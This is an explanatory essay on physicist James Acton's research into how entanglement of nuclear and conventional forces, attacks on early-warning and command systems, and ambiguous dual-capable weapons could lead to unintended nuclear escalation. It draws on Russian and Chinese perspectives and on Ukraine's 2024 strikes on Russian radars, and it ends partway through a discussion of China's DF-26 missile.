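# James Acton on nuclear entanglement, artificial intelligence and escalation

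## Who James Acton is and what he means by entanglement

James M. Acton is a physicist who works on nuclear weapons policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He uses "entanglement" to mean the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces, which he argues is now so heavy that a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China could turn nuclear without anyone planning it.

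Acton earned his doctorate in theoretical physics at Cambridge and worked at King's College London before he moved to the Carnegie Endowment, where he holds the Jessica T. Mathews Chair and co-directs the Nuclear Policy Program. The publications listed on his Carnegie page, *James M. Acton*, range from two short books on nuclear disarmament to work on the causes of the Fukushima accident. He has also written about hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and has testified about them to the US House Armed Services Committee. He makes his argument about escalation mainly in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), an article in the journal *International Security*, and in the Carnegie report *Is It a Nuke?* (2020).

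Acton announced on his Bluesky account that he had a contract with Oxford University Press for a book with the working title "Entanglement and Unintended Escalation". He said that he was revising a draft and hoped the book would come out in the second half of 2026. It does not yet have a final title or publication date. According to his Carnegie profile, he was still writing it in September 2026, and its subject is the nuclear escalation risks of advanced nonnuclear weapons and ways to reduce them.

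### Warning, retaliation and the ways a war can turn nuclear

Armed forces depend on satellites, radars, radio links and headquarters to gather information, make decisions and give orders. Together these are called command, control, communication and intelligence systems, or C3I. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the part of C3I that a state uses to warn of nuclear attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Much of Acton's argument follows from the fact that the same hardware often supports both nuclear and non-nuclear operations.

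Satellites in very high orbits give the first warning of a missile attack by detecting the launch in the first few minutes of flight. Ground-based radars then pick up the warheads and confirm their course. *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a volume of Russian and Chinese views that Acton edited, estimates that this happens ten to fifteen minutes before impact. Having two kinds of sensor matters because either can mislead. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible missile from an American submarine. Many analysts believe that Russia's satellites, which were working at the time, helped its officers recognize the mistake. Staff at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, have only two or three minutes to evaluate the first signs of an attack.

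Warning also matters for a survivable second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear first strike and still retaliate with devastating force. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks survive because an enemy has trouble finding them. Silos can't move, so a state that relies on them may plan to fire its missiles before the incoming warheads land, a posture called launch under attack. This plan fails without satellites to give the first warning. Russia relies on this posture more than the United States does because silo-based missiles with several warheads each make up the main part of Russia's strategic force.

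Acton is concerned with inadvertent escalation, one of several ways a nuclear war could start. Leaders authorize a military operation, their forces carry it out as ordered, and it sets off an escalation the leaders never intended. In deliberate escalation, by contrast, a leader decides that using nuclear weapons first will leave the country better off. Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, lists possible motives, including preempting an attack the leader believes is coming and coercing an adversary into backing down. An accidental launch happens without a decision to use nuclear weapons, because equipment fails or control over the weapons breaks down.

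The last step of an inadvertent escalation may still be a deliberate order. A president who fires first in the mistaken belief that enemy missiles are about to fly has made a decision, which would count as preemption on Bunn's list, but nobody chose the chain of events that produced the belief. Pointing to an infallible launch system or a rational leader therefore only partly answers Acton.

### What counts as entanglement

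Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, use "entanglement" for any interaction between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains. The first form is dual-use command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I). American early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack on the United States, and they also alert regional defenses to conventional missiles. Earlier warning lets those defenses protect a larger area. A Chinese commander trying to get conventional missiles through to targets around Taiwan therefore has a sound conventional reason to destroy a satellite that the United States also relies on for nuclear warning. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls such a strike an incidental attack, in which the attacker is trying to win the conventional war and degrades the victim's nuclear command system as a side effect.

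Nuclear and conventional weapons can be hard to tell apart. China's DF-26 missile reportedly accepts either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and other Chinese missiles come in nuclear and conventional variants that look much the same. Nuclear and conventional forces can also share bases. Russia keeps its strategic bombers at the same airfields as other aircraft, so a raid on the other aircraft could destroy part of the nuclear force.

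The remaining form consists of nonnuclear threats to nuclear forces and the C3I that supports them, and it does not depend on sharing. Russian leaders, for example, fear that American cruise missiles with conventional warheads could destroy much of Russia's nuclear arsenal on the ground. Acton ranks this form as the most important in the preface to the 2017 volume.

Some scholars of China's missile force prefer a narrower definition, which leaves out the use of conventional forces for a disarming first strike. On that definition, entanglement depends largely on how one state builds and bases its own forces, and that state could end it with separate bases, distinguishable missiles and a separate command network. On Acton's definition, the same state would remain entangled for as long as an enemy's conventional weapons could reach its nuclear forces, so any solution would also have to address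 the enemy's arsenal. A scholar using the narrower definition can therefore find China's missiles less entangled than many fear without contradicting Acton. His broad definition suits the study of how a war might escalate, because a frightened government will not care which kind of overlap frightened it, but it groups together problems with quite different solutions.

### How old the problem is

Barry Posen, a political scientist, made the Cold War version of the argument in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). He held that NATO's conventional operations could wear down Soviet nuclear forces as a side effect, and that Soviet leaders might react as if NATO had intended it. One of his cases was naval warfare off the Soviet Union's northern coast, where many of its missile submarines were based.

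The danger Posen described came largely from fighting close to nuclear forces. Acton's 2018 article is about the growing threat from nonnuclear weapons to C3I assets in space or far from any likely battlefield. A war over Taiwan could now endanger a satellite 36,000 kilometers up that is used to detect missiles aimed at North America. Acton also gives more weight to attacks on the United States, a source of escalation that he, Li and Zhao think has been neglected since the Cold War.

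The change since the Cold War is one of degree. The Russian contributors to Acton's own volume point out that the Soviet Union also kept nuclear and general-purpose forces together, for economic and administrative reasons. Acton therefore slightly overstates the separation in an interview remark, quoted in Brown's *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, that the two domains were "largely distinct" during the Cold War.

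In his 2019 paper, Acton gives four reasons why the problem is growing between the United States and its rivals Russia and China. Nonnuclear weapons have become better at threatening C3I. The United States relies more on dual-use systems, and Russia and China probably do too. Cost-cutting after the Cold War left the American nuclear command system with fewer backups. And all three militaries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on an opponent's C3I. Acton acknowledges that public information does not show whether Russia and China have also lost backups. He thinks it highly likely that any two nuclear-armed states would face similar risks, but says he has not done the research to judge how severe they are.

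### The view from Moscow and Beijing

Americans had held this debate almost entirely among themselves, and had focused mostly on a war with China, even though the danger depends on what the other side believes. For the 2017 volume, Acton therefore recruited two teams. Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin (a retired major general) and Petr Topychkanov wrote on Russia, and Tong Zhao and Li Bin wrote on China. Acton asked each team how serious the risks were and how closely its views matched those of its country's strategists.

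Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov begin with "air-space war", a concept they place at the center of current Russian strategy and regard with some exasperation. Russia's Military Doctrine makes warning of an "air-space attack" a leading task of the armed forces but never defines the term, and Russian theorists have not settled whether such a war would be nuclear or conventional. As far as the three authors can tell, the scenario resembles NATO's 1999 campaign against Yugoslavia, with days or weeks of conventional air and missile strikes, this time on Russia. Since Russian defenses could not stop all of them, Moscow might resort to limited nuclear use to force the United States and its allies to back down. The state armaments program through 2020, as announced in 2011, allotted about a fifth of its funds, some 3.4 trillion rubles, to air-space defense. The three suspect that the concept appeals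 partly because it gives the military and the arms industry budgets and a sense of mission.

They see no sign that the United States has the means or the plans for such a war. They are also skeptical of the related fear of a conventional disarming strike. Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, said that precision weapons could destroy 90 percent of Russia's strategic forces within hours. In response, the chapter cites Russian military analysts who calculated that an attacker would need 14 cruise missiles with an accuracy of 5 meters, or 35 with an accuracy of 8 meters, to be 95 percent certain of hitting one missile silo. With an accuracy of 8 meters, attacking the roughly 90 silos at Tatishchevo would take 3,150 missiles. That is half of the roughly 6,300 Tomahawks that, according to unconfirmed reports, the United States could deploy by 2020, and Tatishchevo is only one of Russia's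 missile fields.

The fear still matters. The authors suggest that Russian leaders worry about the credibility of their own deterrent, because an enemy might doubt that Russia would answer a conventional attack with a massive nuclear strike that would bring massive nuclear retaliation. That is why they are interested in limited nuclear strikes, which Moscow might order early, or even preemptively, if it took an American conventional campaign for an attack on its nuclear forces.

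Escalation could also start in space. Russian planners treat communication satellites as fair targets in a conventional war, and many of these share the geostationary belt above the equator with early-warning satellites. The authors see a "very high probability" that fighting there would destroy a few warning satellites by mistake. If Russia lost its own, commanders might begin preparing missiles for launch, though they would normally wait to launch until radars confirmed an attack or were destroyed. Hypersonic gliders weaken that safeguard because they fly too low for radars to detect until three or four minutes before impact. Russia would therefore have to decide whether to launch on satellite data alone.

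Zhao and Li drew on Chinese publications, interviews and a closed roundtable with senior experts, and report that Chinese strategists have hardly considered the problem. China's only direct nuclear crisis was the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, and its military has traditionally assumed that top commanders can control the course of a war. Some Chinese experts recommend destroying American early-warning satellites in a war over Taiwan, and expect Washington to understand the limited purpose. They reason that because China could not disarm the United States, nobody would mistake the strike for an attempt to do so. Zhao and Li object that Washington might instead suspect China of preparing a small nuclear strike meant to frighten.

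The two authors also argue that China mixes nuclear and conventional missiles mainly for engineering and logistical convenience, not to shield the conventional ones, as many foreigners suspect. But Chinese experts have since noticed that the mixing does offer this protection, and so are reluctant to separate the two.

Both teams think the danger is real and growing, and that their own countries' strategists are complacent about it, but they disagree about its size. The Russian team believes that even a local conflict could escalate rapidly into global nuclear war. Zhao and Li call the risks "somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe", citing China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, its highly centralized command, and doubts among Chinese technical experts about the value of anti-satellite weapons. The positions reverse on cyberattack. Zhao and Li report acute concern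 in China about intrusions into nuclear C3I, whereas the Russian team thinks the systems that command Russia's strategic forces are too isolated to be vulnerable, though it concedes that secrecy prevents firm conclusions.

Differences in posture explain much of this. Russia plans for launch under attack and keeps open the option of using nuclear weapons first, while China in 2017 did neither. But China's no-first-use pledge calms a crisis only if Americans believe it, and Zhao and Li acknowledge that many do not. Both teams describe complacency about inadvertent escalation. Acton argues in his concluding chapter that leaders who think such escalation improbable have less reason to guard against it in peacetime and are more likely to read an ambiguous event as deliberate in wartime. He also says his contributors are unusual in their own countries for worrying about the subject, so their chapters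 are better evidence of what Russian and Chinese strategists overlook than of how either government would behave in a war.

*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (2023) reports that Chinese strategists increasingly believe US nonnuclear capabilities threaten China's nuclear forces, and that China has come to rely more on counterspace, cyber and electronic weapons that can target US missile defense. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) attributes the state of the US-Chinese nuclear relationship more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate design. Acton wrote in 2019 that China appeared to be considering launch under attack, perhaps only during crises. China's no-first-use pledge would then be less reassuring, because a false alarm could lead Beijing to fire first while believing it was retaliating.

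## How an attack on command and control could lead to nuclear war

*Escalation Through Entanglement* assumes four trends, which Acton listed again in 2019: nonnuclear weapons can reach more C3I, more of it is dual-use, it has fewer backups, and war plans call for attacking it. If these assumptions hold, incidental attacks on C3I become likely in a large war between the United States and Russia or China. The victim may then misjudge the attacker's purpose, or judge it correctly and still see a reason to escalate.

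### How well the premises hold up

In 2007 China destroyed one of its own aging weather satellites with a missile fired from the ground. That satellite was in low orbit, and the main American early-warning satellites are far higher. Gallagher and Sankaran's *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* describes Chinese and Russian work since then on weapons that could interfere with satellites at those altitudes. Bahney and Péczeli's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making*, a 2021 paper for a study supporting US Strategic Command, cites a 2019 American intelligence assessment that China "probably" intended to build weapons able to reach geostationary orbit. So in 2018 the threat to the most important satellites was still partly a forecast. Ground stations were in more immediate danger. The Russian contributors to the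 2017 Carnegie Endowment volume thought that Russia could strike selected warning radars in Britain, Greenland and Alaska without nuclear weapons, although its ability to hit American strategic sites this way was very limited.

The second premise is truer of some systems than of others. American warning satellites do both jobs, but most of the big ground radars do not. In 2019 Acton judged that only one of them, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to contribute much to defense against nonnuclear ballistic missiles. An enemy would have little reason to attack the others in a conventional war until such missiles had longer ranges. Russian and Chinese warning radars generally cannot detect the nonnuclear weapons the United States has now, but they can track American satellites, so the United States might attack the radars to protect its satellites.

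Bahney and Péczeli give mostly mundane reasons for mixing nuclear and conventional systems. Aircraft and missiles that can do either job make a force cheaper and more flexible, and a mixed force needs a command system that can handle both. Governments also want rivals to believe that attacking a mixed base risks nuclear war, but once a war begins they would prefer that it did not. If they are right, separating the systems would mean giving up real savings, which helps explain why the mixing persists.

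The evidence that redundancy is shrinking comes from the United States. Acton (2018), in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities*, a brief based on the article, describes a system that relies on a fairly small number of highly capable assets. In the article, Acton concludes that even limited strikes on early-warning systems could undermine the country's ability to monitor a nuclear attack. The satellite fleet was small, and in 2018 the Air Force announced that it intended to cancel the seventh and eighth satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System, which detects missile launches. According to *Big, fat, juicy targets*, rising costs and the satellites' vulnerability seem to have motivated the decision. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, so an attacker could concentrate on the few that watch the relevant launch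 areas. The Air Force planned to move to a new generation of satellites, which supporters described as more robust. Acton's conclusion about limited strikes therefore applies to the 2018 fleet, and better satellites could change it.

War plans are secret, which makes the fourth premise the hardest to check. The Pentagon did publish the aims of Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting an enemy that tries to keep American forces out of a region, which included disrupting the enemy's command and surveillance systems. But Acton concedes in *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that the concept was classified and still under development, so any discussion of it was speculative. NATO's position in the Baltic region is another clue. It had few forces in and around the Baltic states in 2019 and would have needed time to reinforce them. Acton thought the United States would probably try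 to gain that time with conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including strikes on C3I.

Bahney and Péczeli expect attacks on command systems to begin even earlier, during a crisis, because cyber and anti-satellite operations can be reversible, hard to attribute and invisible to the public. In their account, the attacker also wants to show it is willing to run risks. Some of the attack's value therefore comes from alarming the victim, which makes the attack only partly incidental.

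### Crisis instability

The oldest of Acton's three mechanisms is crisis instability, in which a government fears that it is about to lose its nuclear forces. If the United States bombed Chinese air-defense radars to clear a path for its aircraft, Beijing might conclude that its nuclear missiles were the next target, because the same radars help protect them. Acton points out that governments tend to be pessimistic about how well their nuclear forces would survive, and that war would make them more pessimistic. He also cites Chinese strategists who argue that the United States might destroy China's nuclear missiles one by one and call each strike an accident.

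Beijing could respond by dispersing its mobile missiles, and Moscow could put its bombers on alert. Either might issue nuclear threats or give field commanders advance authority to launch. Some of these steps would make the nuclear forces safer, but Washington could see them as preparations for a nuclear attack. When Acton wrote, China appeared to store its warheads separately from its missiles. Going on alert would therefore have sent a conspicuous signal, and the missiles would have been especially vulnerable while crews fitted the warheads. Acton and colleagues think Russia might resort to limited nuclear strikes in an extreme case.

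In 2018 they did not expect the United States to share this fear, because neither Russia nor China could disarm it. They acknowledged that this could change, most likely if US communications with its nuclear forces became vulnerable.

Crisis instability has the best historical support of the three mechanisms. During the Cold War, fear of a first strike led governments to disperse their forces in crises, though it never led to nuclear use. The danger may be growing in China's case. If China planned to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, it could still carry out its plan after losing a warning radar, but it could not if it planned to launch under attack. Acton warned in 2019 that, if China adopted a launch-under-attack plan, strikes on its warning systems might convince Beijing that it had to use its missiles or lose them. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, discussed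 in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, says China has several large warning radars and infrared satellites.

### Misinterpreted warning

The United States is the most likely victim of misinterpreted warning. American leaders could be certain that their missile submarines would survive and still wrongly believe that a nuclear attack was coming. This mistake about the enemy's intentions differs from crisis instability, which arises when a state doubts the safety of its own forces.

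The mistake could happen in a war with China, perhaps over Taiwan. In this scenario, China is losing, and regional defenses alerted by an early-warning satellite are intercepting too many of its conventional missiles, so its commanders destroy the satellite to help the next salvo get through.

Officials in Washington now have two possible explanations for the strike. The satellite also watches for nuclear missiles aimed at the United States and supports the defenses meant to stop a small nuclear attack on the homeland, so a country planning such an attack would want to destroy it too. The strike has removed one of the instruments that could have helped officials tell which explanation was correct. Ground radars would still work, but waiting for them would leave less time to decide.

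Acton thinks nuclear use is possible at this point but not the most likely response. Washington could threaten to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued. It could also bomb anti-satellite weapons deep inside China to protect its remaining satellites. If the United States had previously avoided such targets to keep the war limited, Beijing might think the raids were the start of a campaign against its nuclear forces. Washington's original misreading would then have led to crisis instability in Beijing. If the United States did use nuclear weapons, Acton thinks it would more likely launch a limited strike to make China back down than try to disarm it.

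One of Acton's own arguments makes a hasty all-out American launch after an attack on command and control look improbable, but it does much less to rule out threats or a limited strike. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, he considers a Chinese missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. He argues that Washington would have little reason to respond with nuclear weapons while the missile was in flight, because the American arsenal would survive whatever it carried. The arsenal would also survive the loss of a satellite, so Washington could again wait to see whether a nuclear attack followed. But waiting would not prevent such an attack, and the responses Acton expects are mostly attempts to prevent one.

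The risk of escalation also depends on what officials know. The Pentagon openly acknowledges that its satellites support regional defenses, so someone in Washington should be able to suggest the innocent explanation. Acton agrees that awareness could encourage restraint. Bahney and Péczeli worry that even very senior officials on the attacking side might authorize a strike without knowing that its target also served nuclear forces.

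### The damage-limitation window

Even if American leaders understood that China only wanted to win the conventional war, they might still escalate because of what Acton calls the damage-limitation window. US strategy includes trying to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them and intercepting as many of the rest as possible. The United States would need surveillance to find mobile missiles and early warning to guide its missile defenses, so each lost satellite would make the plan harder to carry out. Leaders who thought the war might turn nuclear later could decide to act while they still had the means.

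Fear of losing an option would be enough, even if they did not believe that a nuclear attack was imminent or that their own nuclear forces were in danger. Acton thinks this fear could arise before China attacked anything.

Acton later worried that readers would think he considered damage limitation a good option. In a preface added after publication, he denies that the United States could deprive Russia or China of the ability to retaliate, now or in the foreseeable future. He argues that the United States openly plans for damage limitation and that leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give it up, partly because they might not understand how badly it would probably work. This clarification removes an apparent contradiction, but it makes the mechanism depend on how leaders would think under extreme pressure, which is hard to establish in peacetime.

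Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, write that current US strategy rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war, with victory defined as keeping the damage to the United States as modest as a thermonuclear war allows. American war plans include the option of preemptive strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and political leaders. Supporters of this strategy think the size of the arsenal matters a great deal. Planners generally assign two warheads to each missile silo they target, and China is building hundreds of silos. Some planners also want to be able to fight China and Russia at the same time.

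The opposing school holds that the United States could not meaningfully limit the damage from a war with either country, because its rivals can keep enough weapons safe to inflict a catastrophe and will build more if they have to. Acton and Panda do not take a side in their paper because, they say, the world fortunately lacks the evidence to settle the dispute. But Acton argues in *Optimal Deterrence*, a 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, that adversaries' forces are too hard to destroy for a strategy of limiting damage to bring meaningful benefits.

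The damage-limitation window depends on enough people around the president agreeing with the optimists, whether or not the optimists are right. In the 2026 paper, Acton and Panda attribute American interest in damage limitation largely to the need to reassure allies, who may doubt that the United States would risk destruction on their behalf. A president who kept the option mainly to reassure allies such as Estonia might not start a nuclear war to avoid losing it. Even so, the plans and the officers trained to carry them out would exist whatever the original motive.

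Official policy may be changing. In August 2026 NBC News reported that Elbridge Colby, who was leading the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy, wanted to give damage limitation less emphasis without necessarily abandoning it. He reportedly also wanted more "credible" options for regional nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) welcomes less emphasis on damage limitation but opposes the additional regional options. It argues that preparing to destroy Russian or Chinese forces gives those countries a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. If so, damage limitation makes a crisis more dangerous on both sides, and giving it less emphasis would reduce both dangers. However, more options for limited nuclear strikes could make such a strike a more tempting response to an attack on a satellite.

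### Ukraine's strikes on Russian warning radars

The most obvious objection to all three mechanisms is that none has ever led to nuclear war. Bahney and Péczeli, citing a 2021 Atlantic Council paper by Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa, note that the major powers have used and threatened to use dual-capable weapons for decades without nuclear escalation. They conclude that attacks on dual-use command systems are more dangerous. Acton agrees, but they rely heavily on his work, so their conclusion is not very independent support for his view. Acton makes a similar point about the record of dual-capable weapons. The United States has fired dual-capable cruise missiles near Russia several times but never at it, so those cases provide little evidence of how Russia would react to being attacked.

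In May 2024, Ukraine appears to have attacked two large radars that belong to Russia's system for detecting a nuclear strike. A satellite image from May 23 showed debris at the Armavir site in southwestern Russia, where the radar station had suffered substantial damage. The War Zone's *Strike On Russian Strategic Early Warning Radar Site Is A Big Deal* called this kind of attack apparently unprecedented. The other attack, near Orsk, seems to have failed.

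A Ukrainian intelligence source told Reuters that the radars monitored Ukrainian forces in the south of the country. Acton was skeptical and, according to the Arms Control Association, posted graphs to show how the curvature of the Earth limited what the Armavir radar could detect. In *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition*, Acton (2024) accepts that the radar could probably detect some of the American-supplied ATACMS ballistic missiles that Ukraine fired at Crimea. But these missiles had been getting past Russian defenses without much trouble while the radar was working. The Orsk radar was too far away to help Russian operations in Ukraine. The attack on Armavir may therefore have been incidental in Acton's sense, with a modest military benefit, but the attack on Orsk is much harder to explain that way.

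Because Russia's warning system has some redundancy, Acton doubted that the strikes had done it much harm. He was more concerned that Moscow would expect further attacks, since Ukraine had shown that it regarded such radars as legitimate targets. Russian leaders might also suspect that Washington had ordered the attacks to improve its position for a nuclear war, which Acton considered false but plausible to Moscow. Russia's published doctrine allowed for nuclear use in response to attacks on its nuclear command system, a provision Acton advised taking "seriously rather than literally". He thought nuclear use unlikely because it would be so disproportionate, and worried more that Russia would raise its alert level or step up its threats to deter further attacks. In Angry Planet's *Nuclear Warning Signs in Russia’s War on Ukraine*, he said that the Armavir attack "probably won't induce further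 escalation". He concluded that President Biden should not further loosen the limits on Ukraine's use of American weapons against Russian territory.

No nuclear use followed, which is evidence against any claim that damaging a warning radar will by itself trigger a nuclear response, even from a country whose doctrine mentions one. Acton argued only that the attacks raised a small risk. If such an attack had a one-in-a-hundred chance of leading to nuclear use, 99 out of 100 would still end without it. His claim is also difficult to refute, because a single case without nuclear use is compatible with almost any low estimate of the risk, including one close to zero.

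The case was also a mild test of crisis instability. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow could fear a nuclear strike only if it believed the United States was behind the attack, and most of the warning system still worked. The two mechanisms that Acton added in 2018 were hardly tested, because they mainly concern how the United States would react to attacks on its own systems.

Russia's lesser reactions are more informative, because Acton considered them more likely. When he wrote on June 6, Moscow had said nothing about the strikes, and he thought this was probably out of embarrassment. That silence gives little support to his concern about threats and alerts. But even a Russian threat would have been hard to interpret, because Russian media had already published footage of a tactical nuclear drill in the week the damage at Armavir came to light.

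## Weapons and cyber intrusions whose purpose cannot be read

A government knows it has been attacked when it loses a radar or a satellite, but it may know much less about a missile on a truck, a glider in the upper atmosphere or malware on a server. Acton has written since at least 2013 about how observers in such cases may misjudge which warhead a weapon carries, where it is going or which forces the attacker wants to hit. They may also mistake cyber espionage for sabotage.

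### Prompt global strike and hypersonic gliders

By 2013, the Pentagon had spent more than a decade looking for non-nuclear weapons that could hit distant targets within minutes or hours, an effort known as Conventional Prompt Global Strike. Acton (2013) found in *Silver Bullet?* that the Pentagon had still not decided what the weapons were for. The possible missions ranged from killing terrorists to destroying North Korean nuclear missiles or Chinese anti-satellite weapons.

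The Pentagon preferred boost-glide weapons, in which a rocket accelerates a vehicle to many times the speed of sound and the vehicle then glides through the upper atmosphere to its target. An ordinary ballistic warhead coasts along an arc, so a radar that has tracked part of its path can predict the rest, but a glider flies lower and can turn.

Debate in Washington had centered on a different design. In 2006 the Bush administration announced plans to put conventional warheads on some of the Trident missiles on American submarines. Critics feared that Russia would detect a launch, assume the missile was nuclear and fire back. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, for example, warned that a country might mistake the launch for a first strike and retaliate quickly to avoid losing its weapons. Congress refused to fund the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conventional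 Prompt Global Strike and Long-Range Ballistic Missiles* (2019).

Acton thought this problem, known as warhead ambiguity, deserved attention but had distracted from more serious dangers. One was destination ambiguity, in which a country wrongly concludes that a weapon is heading toward it. For example, Russian officers who saw the launch of a glider bound for North Korea might be unable to rule out a target in Russia. Another was target ambiguity, in which a country misjudges which of its forces the attacker is targeting. China reportedly controlled its nuclear missiles and its conventional anti-ship missiles through a single command system. If the United States attacked that system to protect its aircraft carriers, in what Acton later called an incidental attack, Beijing might think the United States was trying to deprive it of its nuclear arsenal.

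*Debating Conventional Prompt Global Strike* (Acton 2013), a shorter brief on the same findings, adds an example of crisis instability that involves no threat to nuclear forces. American gliders would probably rely on GPS satellites for navigation, so China would have a reason to destroy the satellites. The United States would therefore want to destroy China's anti-satellite weapons early in a war, perhaps with gliders, which would give China a reason to use its anti-satellite weapons even earlier.

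Acton concluded that gliders would tend to worsen every form of ambiguity. The Obama administration argued that they would reduce warhead ambiguity because they do not fly like nuclear ballistic missiles. Acton agreed that the different flight path could help, but an observer whose radars miss the low glide cannot use that path to identify the weapon or work out where it is going.

He also saw a benefit, since the prospect of rapid and unpredictable escalation might discourage an adversary from starting a war. He doubted that the weapons would be much use against mobile missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew almost 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missiles without a single confirmed kill. To find such targets from afar, it would need a network of radar satellites that would probably cost about ten times as much as the gliders. That weakens the case that prompt-strike weapons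 could disarm Russia or China, although even an exaggerated fear of being disarmed can cause crisis instability.

In his later work Acton worries more about Chinese and Russian gliders that might carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, cites reports that at least part of the US intelligence community considered China's DF-17 glider dual-capable. He thought Russia's intercontinental glider, Avangard, was probably only nuclear. He expected American gliders to be only conventional, though Russian officials doubted American assurances of this. He thought the danger probably grows with a weapon's range. No country appeared to have an intercontinental missile that could carry either warhead, largely because a conventional warhead needs accuracy that is hard to achieve at such distances, but he did not expect that obstacle to last much longer.

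### How analysts try to identify a warhead

*Is It a Nuke?* is mainly about pre-launch warhead ambiguity, which is uncertainty before launch about whether a missile or aircraft is carrying a nuclear or conventional weapon. Acton uses "false positive" for an observer mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and "false negative" for the reverse.

Analysts first need to know whether a nuclear warhead exists for a given type of weapon. Direct evidence is rare, because states stopped testing missiles with live nuclear warheads decades ago and apparently never load them on dual-capable systems in peacetime. Over about ten years, official American assessments contradicted one another on whether several Chinese cruise missiles had a nuclear role.

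If a missile comes in separate nuclear and conventional versions, analysts can look for visible differences. One nuclear version of China's DF-21 travels in a flat-topped canister on a two-piece tractor-trailer, while the conventional anti-ship version has a canister with a long nose and a one-piece vehicle, differences that satellites can detect. Versions of an aircraft can be harder to tell apart. In 1978 the United States could not establish from surveillance flights whether the Soviet MiG-23s in Cuba were a conventional export model or a model with a nuclear role. It was not settled until February 1979, when the Cuban armed forces' magazine printed good photographs of the aircraft.

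When a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, analysts can't tell from its appearance which one it has. They have to find the warhead itself, which is small and usually hidden. Specially trained troops or heavily fenced bunkers are clues, but they show only that nuclear warheads could be present. NATO has faced this problem for years in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, where Russia has renovated what looks like a nuclear storage site. The most reliable method is to track each launcher continuously from when it receives its warhead. In a war, camouflage, decoys and attacks on surveillance satellites would make that very difficult.

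The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 produced errors in both directions. The Soviet Union had shipped two nearly identical kinds of coastal cruise missile to the island, one conventional and one nuclear, with about eighty nuclear warheads. American analysts correctly identified the conventional missiles at four sites. The nuclear ones were still in crates, and the analysts assumed they were conventional too. The US military therefore planned an invasion without knowing about weapons that could have hit its ships and its base at Guantánamo Bay. Acton notes, however, that President Kennedy and his advisers probably did know about shorter-range nuclear rockets on the island.

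Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the opposite error about MiG-21 fighters. He argued that "you must assume" nuclear warheads were available for them, although he acknowledged that the intelligence was limited. Kennedy thought the planes probably carried conventional bombs, and he was right. Acton expects most leaders to reason as McNamara did, because mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one seems worse than the reverse and people tend to give bad outcomes too much weight. The crisis is only one case, though, and Kennedy, who would have made the final decision, did not reason this way.

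### Why Acton thinks the danger is greater before launch

Once a missile is in the air, leaders have a few minutes to decide, essentially, whether to fire nuclear weapons or wait. But a mobile missile may sit in the field for weeks before launch, which gives an alarmed government time to put its forces on alert, issue threats or bomb the launchers. Acton thinks a government is more likely to act before a launch than after one, because these steps are much less extreme than using nuclear weapons.

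False negatives also matter more before launch. If a government mistakes an incoming nuclear missile for a conventional one, the mistake adds little to the escalation that the explosion will cause. Before launch, the same mistake could lead the government to ignore a nuclear warning or attack a target it would otherwise have left alone.

When Acton wrote, only the United States and Russia could launch under attack. But many more countries can watch aircraft or missiles near their borders and draw the wrong conclusion. In 2017 North Korea described flights by American B-1B bombers as nuclear strike drills, although the B-1B had lost its nuclear role in 1994.

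Acton gives an example from the last days of the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbors. American intelligence detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter and concluded that the ship was taking nuclear warheads to Egypt. This contributed to an American nuclear alert, which may have prompted the Soviets to begin one of their own. The radiation detector turned out to be unreliable, and Acton thinks the shipment probably never happened. But Washington also called the alert to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt, and the error came from a bad sensor rather than from mistaking one weapon for another. The episode is therefore better evidence of how leaders react to a false report than of how often ambiguous weapons will lead to one.

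Acton also allows that a false positive could make a government more cautious, an effect he calls inadvertent deterrence. He considers acknowledged uncertainty less dangerous than a confident mistake, because leaders who know they cannot tell what a missile carries may be less willing to attack it.

### The DF-26, mistaken both ways

China's DF-26 is an intermediate-range missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, a feature promoted in the Chinese phrase "change the warhead, not the missile". China had apparently kept its nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so an analyst who could identify a launcher's brigade could infer a good deal about its warhead. A DF-26 brigade that trained for both missions would remove that clue. In 2020 Acton could not tell whether China was forming such brigades.

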